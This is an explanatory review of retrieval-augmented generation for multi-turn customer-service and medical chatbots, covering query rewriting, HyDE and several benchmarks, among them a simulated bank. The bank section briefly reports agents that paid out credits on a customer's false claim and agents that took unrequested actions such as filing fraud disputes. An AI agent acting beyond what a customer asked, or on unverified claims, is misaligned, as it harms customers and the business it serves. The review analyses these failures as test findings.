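*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) is a test that measures such losses by comparing each of 750 conversations with a complete question that asks for the same thing. It attributes the drop in performance both to parts of the question lost in rewording and to evidence lost over several turns.

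A company can compare rewriting methods on its own documents without labelling the correct passages. In *Could You Elaborate?*, Markowski, Wojtasik and colleagues propose scoring rewrites by similarity of meaning and by how well the search performs with them. They applied this to dialogues about Polish university regulations.

### Searching with an invented answer

HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings) searches with a made-up answer. A language model writes a short passage that would answer the newest message, and embedding search finds the real passages closest to it. The system then discards the made-up passage and answers from the real ones.

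Given the question "and if I already flew?", the model might write, "Passengers who have completed their trip can apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days." This is false for the example airline, but it mentions bereavement and a completed trip, so its vector is probably close to the right passage's vector. HyDE relies on the vector capturing the topic of the invented answer more than its details.

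That assumption is riskier when a policy is private or unusual. A model that has never seen the policy will write what is typical of the industry. If an airline handles bereavement with loyalty programme vouchers, an invented answer about fares and refund forms could lead the search to the refunds page. A hospital chatbot might invent an answer that names the antibiotic in the national guideline when the hospital's protocol recommends a different one, and the search could then rank the national guideline first.

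Outdated pages add to the problem. If the model learned an old rule in training, its invented answer may resemble the old page more closely than the new one.

### Eight dialogue datasets

*Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (Alushi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 29,872 questions from eight sets of conversations. The main tests used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. For each question, the model received the earlier conversation and, in the RAG versions, retrieved passages. There were also two baselines, one in which the model answered without retrieval and one in which it received only the gold passage, which sets a ceiling on what better search could achieve.

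They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Precision P is the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the chatbot's answer, and

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 can badly misrepresent whether an answer is correct. Suppose the reference is "You cannot claim the reduced fare after the trip." The answer "You can claim the reduced fare after the trip" states the opposite but scores 86%, because it shares six of seven words with the reference, not counting "the". "No, passengers must ask before they travel" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Averages over thousands of answers are more informative than single scores, but a difference of a few points doesn't necessarily mean that more answers are right.

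Doc2Dial comes closest to customer service. In its conversations, an agent advises a user on US benefits, based on the websites of the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The table shows F1 in percent and MRR over the first five results.

| Method on Doc2Dial | F1 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 21.1 | |
| Plain RAG (embedding search) | 26.3 | 0.490 |
| Hybrid search | 27.7 | 0.510 |
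| Reranker | 28.7 | 0.540 |
| HyDE | 28.7 | 0.575 |
| HyDE and reranker | 26.4 | 0.480 |
| Query rewriting | 21.6 | 0.490 |
| Search and answer from summaries | 25.6 | 0.443 |
| Search summaries, answer from full passages | 26.7 | 0.449 |
| Gold passage | 37.0 | 1.000 |

Plain RAG achieved about a third of the gain possible with the gold passage, and a reranker or HyDE achieved about half. Combining HyDE with a reranker was worse than using either alone. Summaries, which helped in some tests with single questions, made the search worse here.

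The next table gives F1 for all eight datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Passages | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Reranker | HyDE | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial | US benefits | 1,238 | 21.1 | 26.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| DoQA | Cooking, travel and film forums | 395 | 21.6 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| CoQA | Stories, school exams, news | 499 | 28.9 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 83.9 |
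| SQA | Wikipedia tables | 185 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 69.6 |
| QuAC | Wikipedia articles | 26,315 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 38.0 |
| QReCC | Wikipedia and other web pages | 19,275 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 54.1 |
| TopiOCQA | Wikipedia, with topic changes | 169,231 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 59.0 |
| INSCIT | Wikipedia, hard questions | 29,497 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 25.9 | 37.2 |

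On DoQA, plain RAG came within two points of the ceiling. With only 395 passages to choose from, the search put the gold passage in the first five results for 97% of questions, which left the other methods almost no room to improve. HyDE did slightly worse.

On INSCIT, plain RAG scored slightly lower than the model without retrieval, but the difference could be due to chance because INSCIT has only 502 questions. The search covered almost 30,000 passages and found the gold passage for only 16% of questions, so the model usually received passages that didn't help. HyDE raised that share to 41% and F1 by almost seven points. In a repeat of the tests with a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, plain RAG scored slightly higher than no retrieval. The 18-point gap between using plain RAG and giving the model the gold passage is much too large to be due to chance.

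Averaged over the eight datasets, HyDE (38.9) and the reranker (38.7) scored almost the same, and both beat plain RAG (35.0). But the reranker did best on CoQA, SQA and QuAC, while HyDE was far ahead on QReCC, TopiOCQA and INSCIT.

Those last three datasets draw largely on Wikipedia, which language models know well from training. The model also had its highest scores without retrieval on QReCC and TopiOCQA. Its "invented" answers were probably often close to the truth, which would make them very good queries. A model has no such knowledge of a company's internal rules, so HyDE's gain of 2.4 points on Doc2Dial is a better guide for customer service. Even that figure may overstate the gain, since the benefits websites are public.

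HyDE's results also depend on which model writes the invented answer, and a larger model does not necessarily write better queries. With Gemma, HyDE again improved MRR on QReCC, TopiOCQA, INSCIT and Doc2Dial, but it did worse than plain RAG on QuAC and CoQA, where it had previously done better.

### Why query rewriting appeared to fail

Query rewriting lowered F1 on all eight datasets compared with plain RAG, including by 4.7 points on Doc2Dial. Yet MRR was identical on six datasets and differed by no more than 0.002 on the other two. Searching with thousands of reworded questions would have changed the rankings much more, so the search apparently never used them.

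Alushi's thesis, which describes an earlier version of the experiment, probably explains the result. The system searched with the conversation history and used the rewritten question only in the final prompt, where it replaced the history. Alushi concludes that the altered question, not poor retrieval, caused the low scores. The team changed something before publication, since the published scores differ from those in the thesis, but the matching MRR values suggest that this part of the design stayed the same.

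In that case, the model received the same passages as in plain RAG but not the conversation, so the drop in F1 mostly measures the effect of leaving the conversation out. This effect is understandable on Doc2Dial, where the right answer often depends on personal details the user gave earlier. The missing conversation is a simpler explanation for the low scores than topic shifts and long chains of references, which the paper suggests as possible reasons.

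So these results are not evidence against rewriting a question for the search. HyDE comes closest to testing such rewriting, because it also replaces the history with text written for the newest message. A sensible design would search with the rewritten question and still give the answering model the conversation.

### What happens in later turns

Alushi and colleagues also measured how plain RAG's MRR changed as conversations went on. It fell steadily on TopiOCQA, where the topic changes every three or four questions, and on INSCIT, where the topic also shifts often. It rose on CoQA and SQA, where a conversation stays with the same text or table and each turn adds useful context. On the other four datasets, including Doc2Dial, it hardly changed up to the fifth turn, but after that it fell on QuAC and QReCC.

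Topic changes are a plausible reason for the falls, but the embedding model may also have contributed. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reads only the first 256 tokens of a text, and the newest message comes at the end of the conversation. A question and its answer together average 57 tokens in INSCIT, so after four or five exchanges the search could miss the newest question. Exchanges in CoQA average only 12 tokens, so this would happen much later there. Late turns also come only from long conversations, which may differ from short ones in other ways.

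The researchers recommend measuring how similar the newest message is to the history. A system could then leave the history out of the query when the similarity is low. This would probably handle the customer's question about a dog, but "and if I already flew?" may also score as dissimilar because it shares few words with the earlier messages. The threshold would need testing on real follow-up questions.

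### How far these results apply to a company's chatbot

Both language models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models would probably make better use of the passages. Replacing Llama with Gemma raised the gold-passage score on Doc2Dial from 37.0 to 42.7 and on DoQA from 38.2 to 52.9, so the ceiling depends partly on the model. The embedding model is also small, and because of its 256-token limit it would ignore about half of an average QuAC passage. (Some of the Gemma results need checking, too. On both QReCC and TopiOCQA, the published scores with and without retrieval are identical, which could be a copying error.)

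The ceilings are also low because of how answers are scored. Many reference answers in Doc2Dial are questions from the agent, who needs more information before giving advice. A chatbot scores badly on these if it answers directly, even correctly, or if it asks a good question in different words. In DoQA, people often answered from personal experience. Scores on CoQA are much higher, partly because its answers average only four tokens and are easy to match.

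None of the eight datasets consists of medical conversations. The earlier answers in each conversation come from the dataset, whereas a chatbot in real use has to continue from its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones.

### When earlier answers contain errors

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *KnowMT-Bench* with 801 questions: 300 about finance, 300 about law and 201 about medicine. Each question comes at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The researchers wrote the user's questions with the help of a language model, and the model under test answered every one, so its own earlier answers became part of the conversation. They scored only the last answer and compared it with the model's answer to the same question asked alone.

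In one conversation, the user asks how vehicle taxation in the UK has changed over the past century, then what the current policies are, and finally which two additional documents drivers need when taxing a vehicle in Northern Ireland. The last question is complete on its own, which the comparison requires. The benchmark therefore measures how earlier answers affect a later one, not how well a search handles pronouns and missing words.

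The scoring suits long answers better than word overlap does. One language model split each answer into single statements, and another judged whether the reference answer supported them, contradicted them or did neither. The second model agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 83% of cases. The factual score combines the share of statements that the reference supports with the share of required facts that the answer covers. A separate contradiction score does the same for statements and facts that conflict.

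The factual score was lower in conversation for 12 of 13 models, and the contradiction score was higher for 11. The drop in factual score varied widely. GPT-4o's score fell from 29.0% to 28.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 28.2% to 27.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 24.3% to 19.5%.

DeepSeek-V3's drop came mostly from added material that the reference didn't cover, which may be irrelevant but isn't necessarily false. The share of its statements that the reference supported fell from 21% to 16%, while the share that contradicted the reference barely changed, from 3.9% to 4.0%. The model covered 49% of the required facts in both settings. Added material matters less than a wrong answer, though a patient could still miss a warning in a long reply.

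The number of turns only slightly affected the factual score and had no clear effect on contradictions, but answers became wordier as the conversation grew. The quality of the earlier answers seems to matter more. When Chen and colleagues replaced a small model's earlier answers to 100 finance questions with correct ones written by people, its last answer was better than when it had no history.

They also took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well on its own and changed the content of the previous turn, sometimes planting errors. Correct but irrelevant text lowered the factual score, irrelevant errors lowered it further, and errors about the same subject lowered it most. Since the researchers had picked questions with unusually good scores, some decline was likely after any change, but that wouldn't explain why related errors had the largest effect. In a clinic's chatbot, a wrong statement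 about a drug's dose early in the conversation could affect later answers about the same drug.

The researchers then compared four ways of searching for passages for the smallest Qwen model in the test, Qwen-2.5-7B, to use in its answers. The table combines all three fields.

| Search | Factual score | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|
| None, question asked alone | 19.9% | 3.5% |
| None, in conversation | 17.7% | 3.8% |
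| With the question, asked alone | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| Last turn only, with the newest question | 40.2% | 2.3% |
| Last turn only, with the whole conversation | 39.7% | 2.6% |
| Every turn, with the newest question | 41.0% | 2.0% |
| Every turn, with the whole conversation | 37.8% | 2.4% |

Retrieval more than doubled the factual score in conversation. Searching at every turn with the newest question worked best, presumably because it also made the earlier answers more accurate. A cautious reading is that retrieval removed most of the damage from conversation. The paper calls this a reversal, but the factual score was only 0.2 points higher than when the question was asked alone, and the contradiction score was still slightly higher.

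Searching with the whole conversation was half a point worse than searching with the last question alone when the model searched once, and three points worse when it searched at every turn. The last question was already complete, so the history could only add noise. For a message like "and if I already flew?", which depends on earlier turns, searching with the newest message alone would probably do much worse.

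Chen and colleagues probably also measured larger gains from retrieval than a company would see. They built the index from the reference documents for their own questions, so it was meant to contain every answer. A help centre's index has gaps and outdated pages, and a chatbot that searches it at every turn has more chances to retrieve an outdated page.

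## What tests on customer support show

Customers often ask a company to do something, and the right action depends on their account as well as on the company's policies. A passenger who writes "Please cancel my trip and refund me" may hold a refundable ticket, a Saver ticket or one from a travel agency. The chatbot has to look up the booking, find the rules that apply, notice if one rule limits another, and cancel the right flight. Even a chatbot that describes the refund policy correctly can make a mistake in these steps and refund the wrong amount.

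Tests that compare a written answer with a reference answer miss such errors. Doc2Dial's users mention personal details, and Airbnb's test used real cases, but both tests score only the system's written answers. To test whole tasks, researchers also need a customer who responds, account records that change, and a way to check the result. Because real account records are private, public tests tend to use either real questions without accounts or invented accounts.

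### Real questions to a help centre

*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 questions that customers sent to Wix, which makes website-building software, and the 6,221 help articles for answering them. Wix's support experts wrote the reference answers from the articles alone, and 27% of the answers draw on more than one article.

One customer wants to change a password but can no longer open the old email account, though a recovery phone number is on file. The reference answer gives 11 steps for getting back in with a text message, then 11 more for changing the email address. A chatbot that retrieved only the first 11 steps would leave the account tied to an address the customer can't open.

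Nearly a third of the articles are about features that customers have requested and that Wix may not offer yet. Writing such articles is useful for any company, because a chatbot can then retrieve the fact that a feature is unavailable instead of guessing when it finds no information.

The researchers compared BM25 with embedding search on these questions and on two other sets. For one set, a language model condensed each of 200 conversations with Wix's chatbot into a single question, and experts then checked the questions. For the other, GPT-4o wrote one question from each article. GPT-4o also scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the needed information the search found and how well the final answer matched the reference answer. The table shows the results when GPT-4o also wrote the answers.

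| Questions | Information found, BM25 | Information found, embeddings | Answer score, BM25 | Answer score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customer questions | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Condensed from conversations | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the articles | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Both search methods look almost perfect on the questions that GPT-4o wrote, partly because each question takes only one article to answer. A company that tests its chatbot only on such questions would badly overestimate how well its search works.

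Embedding search found clearly more of the needed information on the other two sets, but the answers barely improved. GPT-4o may have learned some of Wix's public help pages in training. The scoring was also lenient, because GPT-4o graded its own answers and was told to ignore extra information unless it would stop the customer from solving the problem.

Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, later tested a Microsoft agent that can search repeatedly, look for terms inside a document and open the full text. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 0.96 on the real questions. They compare this with 0.85 for embedding search and 0.83 for BM25, the same scores GPT-4o got in the original test. The model therefore seems to differ as well as the search method, and some of the gain probably comes from the newer model.

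The Microsoft agent's repeated searches also used more tokens than a single search: 2.6 times as many on a set of difficult research questions and 7.8 times as many on financial reports. In trial deployments, Microsoft sends simple questions to ordinary RAG and only complex ones to the agent. This division seems right for a help centre like Wix's, where a single article answers most questions.

### A simulated bank

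WixQA's reference answers don't depend on the records in a customer's account. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank to test search and action together. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released the test in March 2026.

The bank's knowledge base has 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. They cover accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures for employees. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires 9.5 actions and information from 18.6 documents. The longest task requires 33 actions.

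An agent acts through tools, functions for tasks such as looking up a customer or freezing a card. It starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the page on closing accounts can't close one.

GPT-5.2 plays the customer and follows a script with conditions. In one script, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. At the end, software compares the bank's database with the correct final state. The agent gets no credit for a nearly correct result or, as Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* points out, for a convincing conversation.

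In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under the bank's procedure, the agent must check for open disputes, pending replacement cards, the age of the account and any unpaid balance. The agent finds that the customer owes $75 and, with permission, pays it from the customer's checking account. It must then check whether the bank has already tried to keep this customer in the past year, and record the reason for leaving. Because the customer has had the card for three years, the bank's policy is to offer to waive the fee for a year. The customer, who didn't know about this offer, accepts it and keeps the card. An agent that closes the card as asked fails the task.

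Another task tests whether an agent avoids relying on outdated passages. A business owner wants one checking account and one savings account, and several of each meet the stated requirements. The choice among them depends on promotion notices, but the October notices expired two days before the conversation. An agent that follows the expired notices opens the wrong accounts.

Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that the listed documents were enough to complete each one. In a sample of 194 conversations, the simulated customer made only four mistakes that made success impossible. The larger limitation is realism. Language models wrote most of the documents from one consistent database, so they are probably tidier than a real bank's. The simulated customers also write more clearly than many real ones. However, the scripts are designed to steer conversations towards difficult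 cases, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent would fail most routine requests.

### How the search methods compared

The researchers gave agents one of four ways to search: BM25, embedding search with an OpenAI model, embedding search with a Qwen model, or a terminal. Agents with the terminal typed commands to list the document files, search them for exact words and open them. All agents wrote their own queries and could search any number of times.

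The next table averages success and searches over five models and a version of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning performed best with every method.

| Search method | Average success | Best success | Searches per task | Minutes per task, Claude Opus 4.5 | Minutes per task, GPT-5.2 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.0% | 24.5% | 11 | 2.7 | 16.4 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 16.9% | 23.5% | 10 | 2.7 | 18.9 |
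| Qwen embeddings | 17.1% | 24.7% | 10 | 3.0 | 22.2 |
| Terminal | 19.2% | 25.5% | 29 commands | 3.0 | 26.1 |

Keyword and embedding search did equally well, and adding a reranker made no significant difference to success. An agent whose first query fails can try other words, which makes up for much of the weakness of either method. The two methods often differ a lot when a system searches only once, and Shi and colleagues expect the choice of search method to matter more for chatbots that can search only once or a few times.

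The terminal's two-point lead is statistically significant, but it depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of tasks with the terminal and 19.6% with the better embedding search. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning gained nothing, and the older GPT-4o did worse with the terminal than with any other method. The terminal also lengthened the agent's turns by a median of 6.6 seconds compared with embedding search.

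The choice of model affected waiting time far more. With the terminal, Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost as many tasks as GPT-5.2 in about a ninth of the time. Some of this difference may come from how fast each company's servers were running, but few customers would wait the 26 minutes that GPT-5.2 took.

GPT-5.2 could fit the entire knowledge base of 698 documents in its prompt, but it completed only 11.9% of tasks that way, about half its success rate with any search method. Without documents, no model completed more than 2.3%.

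### Failures with the right documents

The researchers also gave each agent exactly the documents it needed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 39.7%, up from 24.7% when it searched with the terminal. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.5% to 32.7%. On these figures, perfect retrieval would have prevented about a fifth of Claude's failures and a tenth of GPT-5.2's. A real search that found every needed document might prevent fewer, because it would also return distracting ones.

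This is very different from the results for single questions, where Leung and colleagues traced about three quarters of the wrong answers to steps before the model began writing. In a long task, an agent has many chances to go wrong after it has found the right policy. If it takes each action correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a task with 9.5 actions without error is 0.9^9.5, or 37%.

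One task shows why reading the right documents isn't enough. A customer asks the bank, in this order, to:

1. close a savings account;
2. open a business checking account;
3. close a personal checking account;
4. open a new savings account.

The agent has to open the new business and savings accounts before it closes the old savings and personal checking accounts. The bank doesn't open business accounts for anyone with a closed account, so closing the old savings account first would block the business account. Closing the personal checking account first would leave the customer with only a 12-day-old account, and opening a new savings account requires one at least 14 days old. These rules are in separate documents, and an agent can retrieve all of them but fail to account for how they interact.

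The researchers had language models explain the failed conversations and group the explanations. About 5% of failures came from the agent doing things in the wrong order. In about 14.5%, the agent was wrong about how products work together, for example by recommending a savings account for its bonus when another account paid more interest without a bonus. In about 4%, it accepted the customer's claims too readily. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all of their disputes, and many agents paid out the credits even though the system had just shown that a dispute was still under review.

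The largest group, at about 23%, combined inefficient searching with unfounded assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards and never looked at the other accounts. Asking a clarifying question might fix this, but better ranking wouldn't. The percentages are rough, because these four groups cover less than half of the failures and a model's explanation of another model's mistake may be wrong.

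### Succeeding every time

A bank needs its chatbot to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. Shi and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k separate attempts. If pᵢ is the chance of completing task i in one attempt, and there are N tasks, then

pass^k = (1/N) × Σ pᵢᵏ

Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. If a chatbot completes the same half of its tasks on every attempt and always fails the rest, its pass^1 and pass^4 are both 50%. A chatbot with a 50% chance of completing any task on each attempt also has a pass^1 of 50%, but its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

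GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had both the best pass^1 and the best pass^4 in the launch results, but with different search methods. Its pass^1 was 25.5% and its pass^4 was 9.3% with the terminal, compared with 24.7% and 13.4% with Qwen embeddings. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, pass^4 would be 0.255⁴, or 0.4%. Both setups scored far above that, so their successes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

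The published pass^1 to pass^4 values are enough to calculate how many tasks each setup completed in all, some or none of four attempts. The last column shows the expected results if every task had a 25% chance of success on each attempt.

| Successful attempts out of 4 | GPT-5.2, terminal | GPT-5.2, Qwen embeddings | Claude Opus 4.5, documents supplied | Equal 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
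| 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 41 |
| 0 | 59 | 57 | 43 | 31 |

With Qwen embeddings, the agent failed 57 tasks on every attempt, and 13 tasks accounted for more than half of its successful attempts. Claude failed 43 tasks on every attempt even when given the right documents. A customer with one of these requests would gain little by starting the conversation again.

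A chatbot that completes only a quarter of all tasks may still be reliable for certain kinds of request. A company can let it handle those and send the rest to employees, but it needs repeated tests to find out which kinds they are. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 completed 29 tasks in some attempts and not in others, so a single success is weak evidence that a chatbot can complete a task reliably. When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, tests AI data analysts, it counts a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed.

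### Scores since the launch

Models have improved a lot since March 2026. In a later update to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on pass^1 and 20.6% on pass^4. It could choose freely between keyword search, embedding search and a terminal, so its scores are not fully comparable with the launch results. It also searched less than GPT-5.2, about 9 times per task compared with 19.

Sierra attributes the improvement partly to more precise queries. It also found that the strongest agents search again when a customer brings up something new, such as a medical emergency, which may entitle the customer to a different procedure. Weaker agents search at the start and then stick to what they found. Many models also do more than the customer asked, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card.

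By 1 December 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, its listing for the same banking test, was Qwen3.8 Max's 51.3%, twice the best result at launch. Grok 4.6 followed at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The three scores differed by less than one task out of 97, so their order means little.

Some of the increase since March may come from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a corrected version in August and reported that more robust grading had slightly raised scores across the tests it updated that day.

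None of the top three models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Artificial Analysis also names other tested models in its summary, such as Gemma 4 31B and Command A+, but for their low cost or short outputs rather than high scores. It has since replaced the banking test in its main index with a test of business workflows, so it may not have run the newest models on the banking test, and the best current models could score higher than 51.3%. Model makers' own scores are harder to compare, because a maker can choose the search tools and settings that suit its model.

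Even so, the top model fails almost half of these tasks, and its overall success rate doesn't show how many it completes on every attempt.

### Searching past cases

Policies and help pages often don't cover a technical fault, but another customer may have had the same one. Support employees therefore search old cases, and a chatbot can do the same.

In an early LinkedIn study, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graphs for Customer Service Question Answering*, Xu, Cruz and colleagues (2024) argued that ordinary RAG treats old support tickets as plain text and so loses the structure within each ticket and the links between tickets. They stored the tickets as a graph, which raised MRR from 0.522 to 0.927. In a trial that split LinkedIn's support team at random, the median time to resolve an issue was five hours with the system and seven without it. Few studies measure effects on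 real support work. However, the trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much of the saving came from the graph, and outsiders can't repeat it because the data are private.

*RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the best match changes as a case develops. For example, when a customer first reports that nobody can log in, the most useful old cases are those with the same symptom. Once the support employee has ruled out the network and found an expired certificate, the most useful cases are those that reached the same finding, even if they began with a different complaint.

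A language model condenses each closed case into a short timeline, adding an entry whenever the understanding of the problem changes. The search compares the current case with every entry. It returns the whole timeline and marks the matching entry, so the agent can read what happened next.

The researchers tested this on 826 invented cases based on Microsoft's troubleshooting pages for Windows Server. They searched with only the customer's first report, then with 30% and 60% of the messages in the case. They also used real fault reports from Apache software projects, where engineers had marked 30 reports as duplicates of older ones. The table shows how often the search returned at least one case with the same underlying problem.

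| Messages available | Invented cases, plain RAG | Invented cases, RAFT | Apache reports, plain RAG | Apache reports, RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report only | 67.3% | 84.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 30% | 71.9% | 87.1% | 66.7% | 84.0% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 88.8% | 78.9% | 89.5% |

The gains on the invented cases are too large to be due to chance. The Apache results also show a gain, but 17 percentage points on 30 reports is only five reports. The matches also moved through the old case's timeline as intended, from an average of 9% of the way through with only the first report to 54% with 60% of the messages.

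A change of subject also lowered RAFT's hit rate much less than plain RAG's. When the researchers inserted one message from an unrelated case into the longest queries, RAFT's hit rate fell by 9 points and plain RAG's by 49.

Some of RAFT's advantage probably comes from returning shorter texts. Each search could return at most five cases and 6,000 tokens. An original case averages 2,767 tokens, so plain RAG usually had room for about two, while more of RAFT's condensed cases would fit. A search that returns five cases is more likely to include a match than one that returns two. This helps a chatbot with limited prompt space, but it doesn't show that matching by stage is better.

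RAFT found the right case more often, but this gave the agent only slightly more of the solution. With just the first report, the texts RAFT returned supported 56.3% of the correct repair steps, compared with 52.8% for plain RAG. With 60% of the messages, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether an agent or employee would resolve more cases with RAFT.

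Two graph indexes, HippoRAG2 and FastGraphRAG, did worse than plain RAG on the invented cases, which seems to contradict LinkedIn's result. The results probably differ because LinkedIn's graph kept the structure of each ticket, while these two can lose the order of events, as HippoRAG2 did with agents' memory.

Old cases also go out of date, and nobody rewrites a closed case when the policy changes. A refund that an employee correctly approved last year may break this year's rules. RAFT can filter cases by date or product version, but that helps only if the company knows when the rule changed. Where money is involved, the chatbot should also check an old solution against the current policy before repeating it.

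## What tests on medical questions show

Retrieval adds little on medical exam questions because language models have already learned from huge numbers of textbooks, research papers and health websites. GPT-5.2 correctly answers 93% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam without searching for anything. A misleading passage can even cause a model to miss a question it would have answered correctly without retrieval. A customer service chatbot, by contrast, has to look up an airline's refund rules because they appear in few places outside the airline's website.

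### When retrieval helps at all

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, gave four OpenAI models access to a medical knowledge graph. For the exam questions, they used PrimeKG, a public database that links diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. An agent turned each question into database queries and passed the results to the model. For comparison, the researchers wrote four-option questions about invented drugs and diseases, which they put in a separate graph. The table shows the share of correct answers.

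| Model | Exam, no graph | Exam, with graph | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

The graph raised scores on the invented facts by an average of 77 points, from the level of guessing to almost perfect. It changed scores on the exam questions by at most 1.4 points, well within the margin of error.

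The researchers conclude that retrieval helps only when the model hasn't learned the deciding fact and can't infer it. The results with invented facts show that retrieval can supply what a model lacks, but the exam results don't show that the models already knew everything in the graph. GPT-4.1-nano got 29% of the exam questions wrong, so it had room to improve, but the graph didn't help. Exam questions usually describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, so many mistakes may come from poor reasoning, which an extra fact doesn't fix. The agent's queries returned something for 82% of the questions, but they may have returned the wrong facts.

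The gain on invented facts doesn't depend on using a graph. The score was also 100% when the researchers put plain text containing the needed fact into the prompt. This matters because both researchers list addresses at the company whose graph software they tested.

Another test used 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without the graph, the models still matched drugs to diseases about 84% of the time, because drug names contain clues. For example, names ending in "-penem" belong to a family of antibiotics. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, which the models got right in only one of 12 attempts. The questions were multiple-choice, so a hint in the name could be enough to pick the right answer, but it would not help a model answer a doctor's question about the dose of a new drug.

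### When the medical answer has changed

A model may also have learned an answer that was right at the time but is now out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) looked for such cases in Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question and are often updated. It found 512 questions on which the reviewers had changed their conclusion. For instance, a 2011 review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. The 2019 version concluded that they may help, though the benefit may be small.

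Without searching, eight models classified the evidence on a treatment as supporting it, opposing it or insufficient. They gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. Random guessing among the three verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the models relied on outdated memory. Other results in the paper are stronger evidence. On a larger set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, and the models often cited old reviews in their explanations. Older reviews also appear more often in the training data of OLMo 2, the one model whose data are fully public.

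Vladika and colleagues then gave five of the models the summary of the first paper from a search of PubMed, the main database of medical research. The models' scores rose by 3 to 16 points, to between 35 and 42 on a 100-point scale where guessing would earn about 33.

Retrieval helped in both studies because the models lacked the current answer. The gains differ so much partly because the invented-facts test was much easier. Its graph contained every answer, and nothing the models had learned in training contradicted it. The PubMed search returned a single paper, which may have been irrelevant or even a superseded version of the review, and a model may have answered from its training instead of the paper. Most real changes in medicine probably resemble the PubMed test, so a chatbot needs retrieval that finds the current version.

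Whether retrieval improves overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 10% of the questions to a hospital's chatbot concern its own protocols, and retrieval raises accuracy by 77 points on those but lowers it by 2 points on all others. Overall accuracy rises by 0.1 × 77 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.9 points. If only 2% of questions concern the hospital's protocols, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points. A test of only public exam questions would show just the 2-point loss.

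### Eighteen experts check the passages

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check each step by hand to find out where retrieval goes wrong. The test used 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 exam-style questions. For each question, a search returned 16 passages from a collection of research papers, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. The experts compared these passages with the statements a correct answer had to contain.

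| Measure | Patient questions | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the 16 | 28% | 15% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% |
| Essential statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% |

Overall, only 22% of the passages were relevant. The share was lower for exam-style questions, probably because their long case histories contain many details that the search can match but that have little to do with the answer. Tests on exam questions may therefore underestimate how well a search meant for patients' shorter questions would work.

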